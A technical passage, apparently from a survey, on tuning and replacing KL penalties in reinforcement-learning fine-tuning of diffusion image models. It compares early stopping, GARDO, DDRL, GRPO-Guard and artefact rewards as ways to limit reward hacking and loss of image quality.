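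Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation removes the reward's scale, but it makes the effective KL weight, in terms of the original reward, equal to beta times that standard deviation. With a beta of 0.01, a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2 gets an effective weight of 0.002. If the images for that prompt become more alike and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.02, the effective weight drops to 0.0002. The penalty weakens just as the remaining differences in reward become less meaningful, so the comparison above uses only runs without the division.

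The sampler's noise matters as well. In Flow-GRPO's sampler, if fine-tuning changes the predicted velocity by dv, a step of size h at noise level t has a divergence of

KL_t = h (1 + s_t² (1 − t) / (2t))² ||dv||² / (2 s_t²)

*Flow-Factory* (Ping, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for this kind of training, lists the noise schedules that different methods use. Flow-GRPO sets s_t to a constant times sqrt(t / (1 − t)), while DanceGRPO keeps s_t constant. With a constant of 0.7 in both, the schedules are equal at t = 0.5. At t = 0.9, where the layout takes shape, DanceGRPO's schedule gives a KL about six times as large for the same change in the network. At t = 0.1 it gives about three quarters as much, so no single conversion factor for beta can correct for the difference between the schedules.

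Then there is the question of what the code calls KL. Zhu and colleagues replace the exact formula with the plain squared difference between two velocities. In verl-omni, dividing the shift in the mean by the sampler's noise is a setting that the user can switch on for Flow-DPPO. The same library's guide to Flow-GRPO notes that the exact form of the KL regularisation depends on the training configuration. These choices also determine how the number of denoising steps affects the penalty. If the network's velocity changes by the same amount, going from 10 steps to 40 has the following effect:

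| What the code penalises | Over the steps | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL | Sum | About the same |
| Exact KL | Average | Falls to a quarter |
| Squared velocity difference | Sum | Four times as large |
| Squared velocity difference | Average | About the same |

If the code averages the reward term over the steps too, that cancels the change in the second row.

The weight can vary even within one paper. Zhu and colleagues used 0.1 for OCR, 0.08 for GenEval and 0.01 for a combination of rewards, all on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. When they compared weights, training was faster with a smaller weight, but the pictures generally looked better with a larger one.

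### Running a sweep

Before the first run, the experimenter should score the pretrained model on all the metrics and fix everything except beta: the reward and its normalisation, the sampler, the guidance, the learning rate, the prompts and the number of updates. Writing down how much loss on these metrics would be acceptable also helps, because it is tempting to relax the standard after seeing a high reward.

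Start with a run at beta = 0. It shows how much reward is available and which kind of damage to look for. It also gives a rough scale for beta. If the run raises the average reward by G and ends at a divergence D from the pretrained model, the penalised objective has changed by

G − beta × D

At beta = G / D, the unpenalised model and the pretrained one score the same on the objective. With a gain G of 0.3 and a divergence D of 60, this beta is 0.005. Much smaller weights will hardly change the run, and much larger ones will stop most of the learning. Sensible first values to try might be 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.005.

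The estimate requires the true KL, summed over every value in the image and every denoising step, and a reward in the units the update uses. If the code penalises something else, such as a velocity difference, the estimate doesn't apply, and the first weights tried should span several powers of ten.

Early runs need less compute with smaller groups. Zhu and colleagues cut the group size from 24 to 6 for their comparisons, each of which then took under 36 hours on a single H100. Smaller groups also give noisier advantage estimates, so the final candidates should be run at the full group size.

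A useful plot shows the proxy reward, held-out scores and variety against the measured KL for every checkpoint saved during each run, with one curve for each beta. Beta sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, while the measured KL shows how far the model has actually moved. The KL has to be measured with the same formula, sampler and prompts for every run. If a tenfold increase in beta leaves the KL unchanged, the code may have a bug. One possible cause is adding the sampled log-ratio to the loss, where it has no effect on average.

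The curves also allow fairer comparisons than the final checkpoints. *iADD* compares methods by their diversity at a fixed reward of 0.38, and by their reward at a fixed diversity of 1.285. Values of beta can be compared the same way. A setting that is worse than another on both reward and fidelity can be dropped. The remaining settings, often called the Pareto front, trade reward against fidelity.

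The next step is to compare images from the pretrained model and every remaining candidate, made with the same prompts and seeds. Hong and colleagues' test of existing scorers is enough to justify this step. If two candidates seem about equally good, a blind vote is better than the opinion of whoever ran the training.

A trainer might require an HPSv3 score at least as high as the pretrained model's and at least 95% of its variety. In He and colleagues' results, both runs at beta = 0.01 meet these two requirements, and neither run at beta = 0 meets both. But the GenEval score at 0.01 was only 0.81, and the comparison included no weights between 0 and 0.01. The next runs should use weights in that range, perhaps 0.001 and 0.003.

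A metric used to choose beta is no longer entirely held out, because the winning run may have scored best partly by luck. The final check should therefore use a scorer and prompts that played no part in the choice. If the budget allows, it also helps to repeat the chosen run with a new seed.

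## Whether a KL penalty does more than early stopping

A run with a KL penalty often ends with better pictures than a run without one, but it has usually also moved less far from the pretrained model. An unpenalised run produces good models before it produces bad ones, and anyone who saves checkpoints can go back to a good one. A fair comparison therefore uses one checkpoint from each run, both with the same proxy reward. If the penalised checkpoint makes better pictures, the penalty does something that early stopping can't, but if the pictures are equally good, the penalty has only slowed the run down.

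### An idealised case

In one simplified setting, the two are exactly equivalent. Suppose a trainer could adjust the probability of every image separately, and that training raised each image's log-probability at a rate equal to its reward minus the average:

d log p(x) / du = r(x) − average reward

where u is training time. Starting from the pretrained model, this leads to

p(x) = p_pre(x) exp(u r(x)) / Z

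which is the tilted distribution for beta = 1 / u. Every checkpoint of the unpenalised run is then the optimum for some KL weight. Adding a penalty leaves the path unchanged and replaces u with (1 − exp(−beta u)) / beta, which grows more slowly and levels off at 1 / beta. With beta at 0.5, the penalised run needs 1.39 units of time to reach the model that the unpenalised run reaches in 1. It never gets past the model that the unpenalised run reaches in 2.

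Real training leaves this path because all images share the same network weights. An update that makes three dogs more likely can also blur the grass behind them, and a reward based only on the number of dogs does not penalize the blur.

Suppose that the pretrained model draws the right objects on a natural background 50% of the time, the right objects on a blank background 10% of the time, and the wrong objects otherwise. Two fine-tuned models both get the objects right 95% of the time:

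| Model | Right, natural background | Right, blank background | Wrong | Reward | KL from pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.60 | 0 |
| First | 79% | 16% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Second | 20% | 75% | 5% | 0.95 | 1.22 |

The two fine-tuned models have the same average reward, but a KL penalty strongly favours the first. That model is the tilted distribution, which has the lowest KL divergence from the pretrained model of any model with that average reward. So in principle a penalty can do more than early stopping. How much more depends on how far real training departs from the tilted distributions, and on whether staying close to the pretrained model preserves what people care about.

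### The result from language models

The doubt about KL penalties comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to measure how true quality changes as training raises a proxy reward, which would normally take a great many human judgements. Instead, they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called it the gold model. It supplied the labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, from which they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model with PPO to raise the proxy score and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. A simple formula fitted the gold score well:

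gold score = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and a and b are fitted constants.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested the penalty by repeating one run with several KL weights, using a language model and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. Changing the weight didn't change the gold score at a given divergence. A larger penalty only made the run settle at a lower divergence, which the paper describes as "akin to early stopping". The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, but the gold score didn't rise with it. All the paper's other experiments left the penalty out.

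Gao and colleagues matched the runs by KL divergence, and matching them by proxy reward can give a different answer. As an illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.5, and suppose that the proxy score is d without the penalty and 1.25 d with it:

| Proxy score | Gold score without penalty | Gold score with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.23 |

The penalised run looks worse at a proxy score of 2 and better at 5, because it has moved less far at each score and the gold score peaks in between. But both runs peak at a gold score of 1.36, so someone who could pick the best checkpoint would gain nothing from the penalty. Comparing the runs at a single proxy score can therefore make the penalty look better or worse than it is.

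Gao and colleagues warn that the finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves the model, which slows its drift from the initial model. They don't know why this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

The language result may also not carry over to images because the rewards differ. The proxy in the language experiment was a noisy estimate of the gold score, whereas an object-counting reward doesn't measure the background at all. A penalty toward the pretrained model supplies some of that missing information.

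Later work on language models shows that models with similar proxy reward can differ in quality depending on how they were trained. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a KL penalty whose reference they replaced during training. At a similar proxy reward, this gave a much higher gold reward. They didn't compare a fixed penalty with early stopping, so the result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues.

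### Stopping DDPO by hand

Black and colleagues cited the language result when they trained DDPO without a penalty and chose the last checkpoint before the pictures deteriorated.

Choosing a checkpoint by eye uses a person's opinion of the pictures, which a fixed penalty doesn't. A hand-picked checkpoint should therefore be compared with a hand-tuned beta. Choosing by eye is also hard to reproduce, since another person might have stopped earlier or later. And it sets one stopping point for the whole model, even if the images for some prompts deteriorate before those for others.

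Black and colleagues also compared DDPO with DPOK, using DPOK's setup of Stable Diffusion v1.5 with low-rank adapters, the ImageReward reward and nearly identical prompts. They scored 50 images per prompt. After 20,000 reward queries (scored images), DDPO had higher scores than DPOK in every comparison without any KL penalty, and its images still looked good.

However, the penalty was only one of several differences between the runs:

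| | DDPO | DPOK |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | No | Yes |
| Models | One for all four prompts | One per prompt |
| Learning rate | 3e-4 | 1e-5 |
| Images per round | 256 | 10 |
| Updates in 20,000 images | About 310 | 10,000 |

DDPO's 20,000 queries appear to cover all four prompts together. If so, DDPO also had only about 5,000 images per prompt, compared with 20,000 for DPOK. Black and colleagues took DPOK's scores from the DPOK paper, which reports them at a single point in training. These figures are not enough to compare the methods at equal reward or to work out how DPOK would have done without its penalty.

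The comparison does show that an unpenalised run can produce good pictures if someone stops it in time. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score had begun to fall by 25,000 queries. That was only 5,000 queries, or about 20 iterations, after the good pictures, so a trainer who saved the model every 50 iterations could have missed the best version.

Deng and colleagues' test on 45 animal names has a similar weakness, because they changed the algorithm along with the penalty and didn't compare the models at equal reward.

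### Early stopping, KL and smaller adapters

Clark and colleagues compared early stopping with a KL penalty more directly on an image model. They trained with DRaFT on HPSv2 and used PickScore as the held-out metric. They tested early stopping by evaluating checkpoints from throughout one run, and the KL penalty by training several models with different penalty weights.

A third approach, LoRA scaling, multiplies the trained adapter by a constant between 0 and 1. A constant of 0 gives the pretrained model, and 1 gives the fully fine-tuned one. LoRA scaling retained more of the PickScore improvement than either early stopping or the KL penalty.

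This is further evidence that the way a model reaches a given HPSv2 score matters, because some ways led to a higher PickScore than others. It is weaker evidence about DPOK's penalty, because Clark and colleagues computed the KL term only at the last denoising step. PickScore is also a preference model, like HPSv2, so both may miss the same faults.

Jena and colleagues object that LoRA scaling and KL penalties restrain early and late denoising steps alike. They propose restraining the early steps more, to preserve variety, and letting the late steps change the style.

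### Two opposite answers for image models

The two papers that address the question most directly for policy gradients disagree. Liu and colleagues state that KL regularisation is "not empirically equivalent to early stopping". In their learning curves for Flow-GRPO, the penalty slows early training, but the penalised run eventually reaches the same high reward without losing image quality. Liang and colleagues, in their work on learned value functions, conclude that the penalty mainly changes the timescale. When their penalised and unpenalised runs reached comparable rewards, the images showed similar reward hacking.

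| | Liu and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium |
| Source of advantages | Groups of 24 images | A learned value function |
| GenEval reward | Partial credit | 1 if everything is right, otherwise 0 |
| GenEval score of 3.5 Medium before training | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| KL weight | 0.04 for GenEval and OCR, 0.01 for PickScore | Not stated |
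| Evidence on fidelity | Automatic scores and example images | A description of the images |

Liu and colleagues provide the stronger evidence because they report numbers. Their runs with and without the penalty both ended at 0.95 on GenEval, but the image-quality score DeQA was 4.01 with the penalty and 2.77 without it, compared with 4.07 for the pretrained model. They also tuned the KL weight to keep the divergence small and nearly constant during training. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run whose reward keeps rising while its divergence stays nearly constant isn't simply a slower version of an unpenalized run.

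Under GRPO, when all 24 images for a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty still acts on that prompt. The penalty may then pull the backgrounds back toward those of the pretrained model until some images start to fail again. Longer training with the penalty could therefore repair some damage, which early stopping can't do.

But the match at 0.95 is imperfect, because GenEval can't exceed 1 and a run close to that ceiling can keep changing the pictures while its score hardly moves. The comparison should use the first unpenalised checkpoint to reach 0.95. If the reported scores come from a much later one, early stopping would have avoided part of the difference in quality. The runs are also matched on GenEval accuracy, whereas the training reward gave partial credit.

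Liang and colleagues' claim is harder to assess because they don't give the KL weight, any scores for the matched runs, or the model and reward they compared. If the weight was very small, the penalised run would train almost as if it had no penalty, and similar pictures at equal reward would be unsurprising.

### What could explain the disagreement

Classifier-free guidance is a likely cause. Liang and colleagues switched it off in all their experiments, which explains why their pretrained model scored only 0.20 on GenEval. If the penalty's reference also ran without guidance, the penalty pulled the model toward poor pictures. Zhu and colleagues describe this problem and use a guided reference instead. Liu and colleagues started from a score of 0.63, which suggests that they used guidance and so had a much better reference.

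The lower starting point also makes the task harder. For a prompt that the pretrained model gets right with probability q, the smallest divergence that raises the success rate to s is

s log(s / q) + (1 − s) log((1 − s) / (1 − q))

Going from 0.63 to 0.95 takes a divergence of at least 0.29, while going from 0.20 to 0.95 takes at least 1.34. These figures are rough because real prompts differ in difficulty. A penalty strong enough to keep the unguided model close to its reference would also have prevented much of the improvement.

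The two groups may also have looked for damage on different prompts. Liu and colleagues measured image quality on DrawBench, where most prompts have little to do with counting or placing objects. Liang and colleagues describe missing backgrounds and repetitive structures in pictures from GenEval training. Both reports would be right if a penalty protects unrelated prompts well, since training doesn't directly optimize the reward on them, but still allows shortcuts on the training prompts. Liu and colleagues mention that some prompts still showed reward hacking with the penalty.

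The difference in the GenEval reward probably matters less, because neither version scores the backgrounds of correct images.

### A test that would settle it

A convincing test would train one model on one reward with beta at 0 and at three or four positive values, keeping everything else the same. Each setting needs at least three seeds, because the difference between two single runs could be due to chance. The trainer would save checkpoints often and score them all on new prompts, using the sampler users will run.

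The next step is to pick several levels of proxy reward, such as 0.75, 0.85 and 0.92 for GenEval, and find the first checkpoint in each run to reach each level. Several levels show whether the curves cross, as in the language example, and levels below the ceiling keep a long plateau from counting against the unpenalised run. Held-out scores, variety and blind human votes would then show which checkpoint is better at each level. Reporting these results separately for GenEval-style prompts and unrelated ones would test whether both groups are right.

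The test also needs an unpenalised run with a lower learning rate. If slower training preserves quality just as well, the penalty has no advantage over it. Repeating the experiment with and without guidance would test the most likely explanation for the disagreement.

These tests require no new methods, but they would take a lot of compute. At the speed that He and colleagues report, a 2,000-step run takes about 218 GPU-hours, so four KL weights (including zero) with three seeds each would take around 2,600 GPU-hours. The control runs and the repeat without guidance would add to that. Their published runs can't replace the test because they stopped after equal numbers of steps. For OCR, the comparison lacks the unpenalised run's HPSv3 score from when it passed the penalised run's final reward.

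### What to do in the meantime

Early stopping is enough when the unpenalised run reaches the required reward before the images get worse, and when someone can notice the damage. It also takes less compute, because a single run provides many possible stopping points, while each KL weight needs its own run.

Early stopping fails if image quality degrades before the reward is high enough. Suppose a sign-making tool needs an OCR score of 0.90, but the backgrounds start to blur at 0.75. No checkpoint from that run is acceptable, so the trainer has to change the training. This is a risk with rewards such as GenEval, where Liang and colleagues saw hacking very early. Early stopping is also a poor fit when variety shrinks steadily from the start, because there is no obvious last good checkpoint, or when images for different prompts deteriorate at very different times.

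Neither early stopping nor a KL penalty is a safe default for every reward. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) points out that early stopping can end training while true quality is still improving, and that a KL penalty can slow that improvement.

A trainer can check a particular case with one extra run. The trainer notes the proxy reward of the last acceptable checkpoint from the unpenalised run, trains with a penalty until the model reaches the same reward, and compares pictures from the two models on the same prompts and seeds. If the penalised pictures are no better, the trainer can continue the penalised run to see whether it reaches a higher reward without damaging the pictures. If it doesn't, the penalty isn't worth using at that weight. Shrinking the adapter of a later unpenalised checkpoint is also worth trying, since it needs no further training.

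Using a penalty doesn't remove the need to watch the run, since even DPOK's good pictures probably owed something to when training stopped.

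## Remedies when a fixed KL penalty is not enough

A fixed KL penalty pulls every image towards the pretrained model with the same weight, whether or not the image exploits the reward. Sometimes no value of this weight, beta, gives both enough reward and acceptable images. The trainer can then change the penalty, the kind of divergence it measures, the update or the reward.

### Penalising only suspicious images

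He and colleagues argue that only images with an inflated proxy score need a penalty. Their method, GARDO, looks for these images by comparing the proxy with two other scorers, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. The three scores have different scales, so GARDO converts each into a win rate, w, which is the share of the other images in the batch that this image beats on that score. The uncertainty of an image x is

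U(x) = w(proxy score of x) − mean of w(other scores of x)

Suppose an image ranks above 90% of its batch on text accuracy, but above only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward. The average of the last two is 0.25, so the image's uncertainty is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. If it ranked above 80% and 90% of the batch on those two scores instead, its uncertainty would be 0.05.

At first, GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. This share grows by a tenth when a batch's average uncertainty exceeds every value in a window of recent batches, and shrinks by a tenth when the average falls below all of them. In He and colleagues' runs, the share stayed around 10%. A penalized image keeps its reward, so the policy gradient still reinforces it while the penalty opposes this.

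The gate can catch only images that the other two scorers rate poorly. In Hong and colleagues' test, the aesthetic predictor gave the flawed image the higher score in most pairs, so a colourful picture with a broken limb could easily escape the penalty.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the measured KL exceeds 0.0001, and otherwise after 100 updates. Finally, it changes the advantages to protect variety:

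new A = A × d if A is positive, otherwise A

Here d is the cosine distance from the image to its nearest neighbour in the group, using DINOv3 embeddings. A near-duplicate of another good image therefore gets little reinforcement, and being unusual does not help a bad image. As written, the formula also shrinks most positive advantages, because these distances are usually well below 1. This gives bad images more influence relative to good ones, which may explain part of the effect.

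He and colleagues tested GARDO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a KL weight of 0.04, using the same number of updates as in their runs with a fixed penalty:

| Run | Task score | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | OCR 0.58, GenEval 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| OCR, fixed penalty, beta = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| OCR, gate and resets only | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| OCR, full GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
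| GenEval, fixed penalty, beta = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, gate and resets only | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GenEval, full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

On OCR, the full method matched the reward of the unpenalised run and kept HPSv3 at the pretrained level. On GenEval, it prevented about 85% of the HPSv3 loss that occurred without a penalty, but HPSv3 still ended below the pretrained level. Continuing the OCR run from 600 to 1,400 updates raised the task score to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 to 9.51, so longer training still reduced quality somewhat.

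HPSv3 is the best column to judge by because GARDO uses the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward to decide what to penalise, so neither is fully held out. The table shows results for the gate and the resets only in combination, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

GARDO did well on the counting task, where a fixed penalty had hurt performance. It matched the unpenalised model's score of 0.77 on the trained counts and drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the unpenalised model. It was less successful at preserving variety in DiffusionNFT, where it scored 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3 but only 14.57 on variety, far below the pretrained model's 21.84.

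The extra scorers are small, and He and colleagues describe the added computation as negligible for images. They leave open whether the method would scale to video, where scoring takes much more computation.

### What a moving reference gives up

A fixed reference limits the total distance from the pretrained model, and a moving one doesn't. Zhu and colleagues work out the consequence for an idealised case in which training reaches its optimum before each reset. After K rounds, the model's distribution is

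p_K(x) = p_pre(x) exp(K r(x) / beta) / Z

This is the tilted distribution for a KL weight of beta / K. In the earlier example with photographs, paintings and artefacts, a beta of 1 gave 0.5% artefacts. With resets, the share would rise to 15% after the second round and 99% after the fourth.

GARDO resets its reference model at least every 100 updates, so a run of 2,000 updates has at least 20 rounds. If each round reached its optimum, a beta of 0.04 would have the same effect as a beta of 0.002 or less with a fixed reference. Real rounds are too short to reach the optimum, so the model drifts more slowly, but the penalty does not stop the drift. Resetting at a KL threshold also removes the penalty just when the model has moved furthest from its reference.

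In an OCR run, Zhu and colleagues used a reference that followed the model quickly. Training sped up, but the KL divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable, and the images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds. A reference that follows slowly, as a running average of past models, delays this accumulating drift but doesn't prevent it.

Drift isn't always harmful. Ackermann and colleagues' language model had higher true quality when they replaced the reference during training, and a model that can't count has to move far from its starting point to learn how. But a moving reference can incorporate a new exploit as easily as a new skill. GARDO relies on its gate to distinguish the two, whereas Zhu and colleagues keep a second penalty towards the original model.

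### A penalty that grows with the reward

Zhu and colleagues' method, Centered Reward Distillation, also varies the strength of that second penalty from image to image:

weight for image x = r(x) × beta

where r is the raw reward on a scale from 0 to 1. An image that fails completely incurs no penalty, which leaves the model free to make large corrections. A perfect score brings the full penalty, because high-scoring images are where late exploits appear. If the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.9 during training, the average weight rises from 60% to 90% of beta.

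This rule needs no additional scorer, but it penalises a correct, attractive picture as heavily as an exploit with the same reward. GARDO would not penalise the correct picture.

On GenEval, the full method reached 0.93 and raised the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.44 and HPSv2.1 from 0.279 to 0.284. On OCR, it reached 0.92, and ImageReward stayed at the pretrained model's 0.87. DiffusionNFT reached 0.97 on OCR in the same comparison, but its ImageReward score was −0.81, even though Zhu and colleagues picked an early checkpoint to limit the damage.

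Those results also reflect the guided reference and the rest of the method. Zhu and colleagues show training curves and sample images for the reward-dependent weight alone, in which learning is faster and quality barely changes. The weight takes one line of code, so this evidence is enough to make it worth trying.

### Anchoring the model to data

DPOK's penalty compares the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one on images that the fine-tuned model generates. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that this is the penalty's main weakness. Once training moves the intermediate images into regions that the pretrained network rarely saw, its predictions are unreliable, so staying close to them guarantees little.

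In one experiment, Cosmos2.5, a video model from NVIDIA, was fine-tuned with the usual penalty and a high KL weight of 0.1. The measured divergence levelled off midway through the run, but later videos still developed noisy textures, so a stable KL curve does not guarantee stable quality.

Their alternative, DDRL, combines the policy gradient with ordinary denoising training. Its loss is

||e_theta(y_t, t, c) − e||² − A log p_theta(x_(t-1) | x_t, c)

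In the first term, y_t is an image or video from a dataset with noise e added. This term corresponds to penalising KL(p_data || p_theta), often called the forward KL, which averages over the data instead of the model's output. The second term is the policy gradient for a denoising step sampled from the model, with the advantage A divided by beta.

The forward KL protects variety much better. In the earlier example of photographs and drawings of wolves, the usual KL never exceeds 0.69, however rare photographs become. If fine-tuning reduces photographs to one in a million images, the forward KL is 6.2, and it grows without limit as their share approaches zero.

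For strange new images, the usual KL instead appears to give the larger penalty, at 1.06 versus 0.11 for the forward KL in the DPOK example. But the 1.06 assumes that the pretrained model correctly assigns those images a tiny probability, which Ye and colleagues doubt. The data term doesn't use the pretrained model's probabilities. It probably helps because the network has to keep denoising normal images well with the same weights, which makes it less likely to lose its ability to render textures and backgrounds.

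Reversing the KL also changes the optimum, as GX-Chen and colleagues showed. Ye and colleagues correct for this in theory by maximising

E[−exp(−(r(x) − C) / beta)] − KL(p_data || p)

where C = beta log Z, and Z is the normalising constant of the tilted distribution with p_data in place of p_pre. At the optimum, the objective's derivative with respect to p(x) must be the same for every image:

−exp(−(r(x) − C) / beta) + p_data(x) / p(x) = constant

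Setting the constant to zero gives p(x) = p_data(x) exp((r(x) − C) / beta). These probabilities add up to 1, so the optimum is again the tilted distribution.

However, the training code omits the exponential transformation and uses ordinary advantages. Its optimum is therefore closer to GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for the reversed KL, which gave 74% artefacts in the earlier example at a beta of 1. The theorem doesn't cover the version that Ye and colleagues ran, so the support for that version comes from its experiments, although *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes DDRL as validated both theoretically and at industrial scale.

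The evidence for DDRL includes an unusually good human evaluation. Fifteen researchers made about 9,600 blind comparisons of its videos with those from the pretrained model, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. Comparing DDRL with each of these three across two model sizes, two rewards and two video tasks gave 24 matchups, and DDRL won all of them by margins of 3 to 23 percentage points. If the votes were evenly divided, each matchup had about 400, so the standard error of each margin was up to 5 points. The narrowest wins could individually be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all 24.

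Ye and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on OCR. For this test they used images from the pretrained model as the dataset, so the method doesn't require real photographs:

| Model | OCR | ImageReward | DDRL's lead in human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.57 | 1.13 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.85 | 0.80 | 53 points |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.85 | 1.03 | 22 points |
| DDRL | 0.82 | 1.14 | – |

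DDRL scored about 0.02 lower on OCR accuracy but kept the pretrained model's style. The other two methods tended to produce simplified pictures with large, central captions.

DDRL saves memory because it needs no reference model during training, but its data term doubles the number of network evaluations in the update. A version that needs less computation evaluates this term once per generated video instead of at every trained step. After 256 iterations, it scored slightly higher than the full version on text-to-video (0.636 against 0.627) but lower on image-to-video (0.143 against 0.180), so reducing the computation may hurt performance on some tasks.

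The denoising loss can also serve as a warning sign with other methods. Ye and colleagues found that when it had risen by more than 10%, the outputs were mostly hacked.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can magnify the scorer's errors, and He and colleagues suggest omitting the division. A group with a reward spread of 0.01 then has a thirtieth of the influence of one with a spread of 0.3, instead of equal influence.

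In their OCR runs without a KL penalty, this lowered the task score from 0.93 to 0.92 and raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32. The pretrained model's HPSv3 was 9.70, so the change recovered about an eighth of the loss. Variety rose from 18.15 to 19.37, which recovered about a third of its loss. On GenEval, HPSv3 rose only from 6.73 to 6.91.

Removing the division by the standard deviation requires no extra computation, though it can slow learning on difficult prompts. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and one image in 24 succeeds. With the division, that image has an advantage of 4.8, compared with 1 for each success in a group where half succeed. Without it, the advantages are 0.96 and 0.5, so the rare success stands out much less.

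### Making clipping work in both directions

Clipping is supposed to stop an update from reinforcing a step that has already become sufficiently more probable. *GRPO-Guard* reports that clipping almost never does this in Flow-GRPO. The cause is the negative term in the log-ratio derived earlier, −||d||² / (2 sigma_t²), where d is the shift in the mean. Any shift lowers the average log-ratio. If the mean has moved by two sigma_t, the log-ratio averages −2 with a standard deviation of 2. With log-ratio limits of ±1.64, equivalent to DDPO's clip range, about 3% of draws exceed the upper limit and 57% fall below the lower one.

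In measurements on Flow-GRPO, no ratios exceeded the upper limit, while many fell below the lower limit at the last denoising step. Training could therefore reinforce high-scoring samples without effective restraint.

*GRPO-Guard* removes the negative term and the dependence on sigma_t:

normalised log-ratio = sigma_t × (log rho_t + ||d||² / (2 sigma_t²)) = d · z

where z is the random draw. The result averages zero, so both limits can take effect. The method also reweights the steps, because gradients at low-noise steps were about 20 times as large as at high-noise ones. Afterwards the difference was about 2.5 times.

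The main tests used no KL penalty. They covered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters, with DanceGRPO. The held-out score below averages HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, with the pretrained model set to 1:

| Model and reward | Task score, ordinary clipping | Held-out score | Task score, GRPO-Guard | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
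| SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, OCR | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, OCR | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.02 |

The task scores nearly match within each row, so this comparison is fairer than one matched only on training steps. GRPO-Guard removed almost all the damage in three of the four cases, but only about a third for GenEval on Stable Diffusion. Its Stable Diffusion runs also used a third of the baseline's learning rate, which may explain some of the improvement.

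The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* compares the method with a KL penalty on the OCR task. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.04 slowed Flow-GRPO considerably. GRPO-Guard learned faster and reached a higher held-out score, and it kept its lead when both methods had the penalty. But 0.04 is a fairly strong weight and the only one tested in the supplement, so a smaller weight might have closed part of the gap.

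Better clipping can't repair a flawed reward, as *GRPO-Guard* acknowledges, and it still doesn't limit the total drift from the pretrained model.

### A reward for the absence of artefacts

The artefact detector that Hong and colleagues built, ArtifactReward, adds a missing criterion to the reward. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing vision-language model, and asks whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is

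p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Hong and colleagues rewrote the question instead of retraining the model. They collected about 200 generated images, with and without artefacts, and had a language model revise the wording repeatedly until the answers matched the labels better. The final wording includes instructions to look for odd lighting, placement and blending, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

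On the 202 pairs described earlier, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 and tied in two, an accuracy of 80%. ImageReward, the best existing scorer, reached 68%. If any of those pairs also helped shape the question, the 80% is somewhat inflated.

Adding it to other rewards made the Janus-Pro images more realistic, according to GPT-4o's scores on WISE:

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | With ArtifactReward | Realism, 7B | With ArtifactReward |
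|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The untrained 7B model scored 0.55 for realism. Training on HPS lowered this score without the addition but raised it with the addition. The aesthetic score fell from 0.65 to 0.58, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

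Janus-Pro is autoregressive, so these results don't show how well the method works on a diffusion model. The main extra computation is running another 7-billion-parameter model on every training image. ArtifactReward is also a new proxy, and long training may produce artefacts that it misses. The small dataset helps here, because the trainer can label a few dozen new failures and optimise the question again.

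### Training on several rewards at once

An additional reward can cover qualities that the main one leaves out. When Liang and colleagues added HPS to the GenEval reward, the images kept the requested objects and regained richer backgrounds. Their method learns a value function, using a shared network with a separate output head for each reward, because a single head has to predict rewards with different scales and meanings, which makes its baseline less accurate.

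They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 300 iterations on each reward alone and on three rewards together, with equal weights:

| Reward | Pretrained | Trained alone | All three, separate heads | All three, one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
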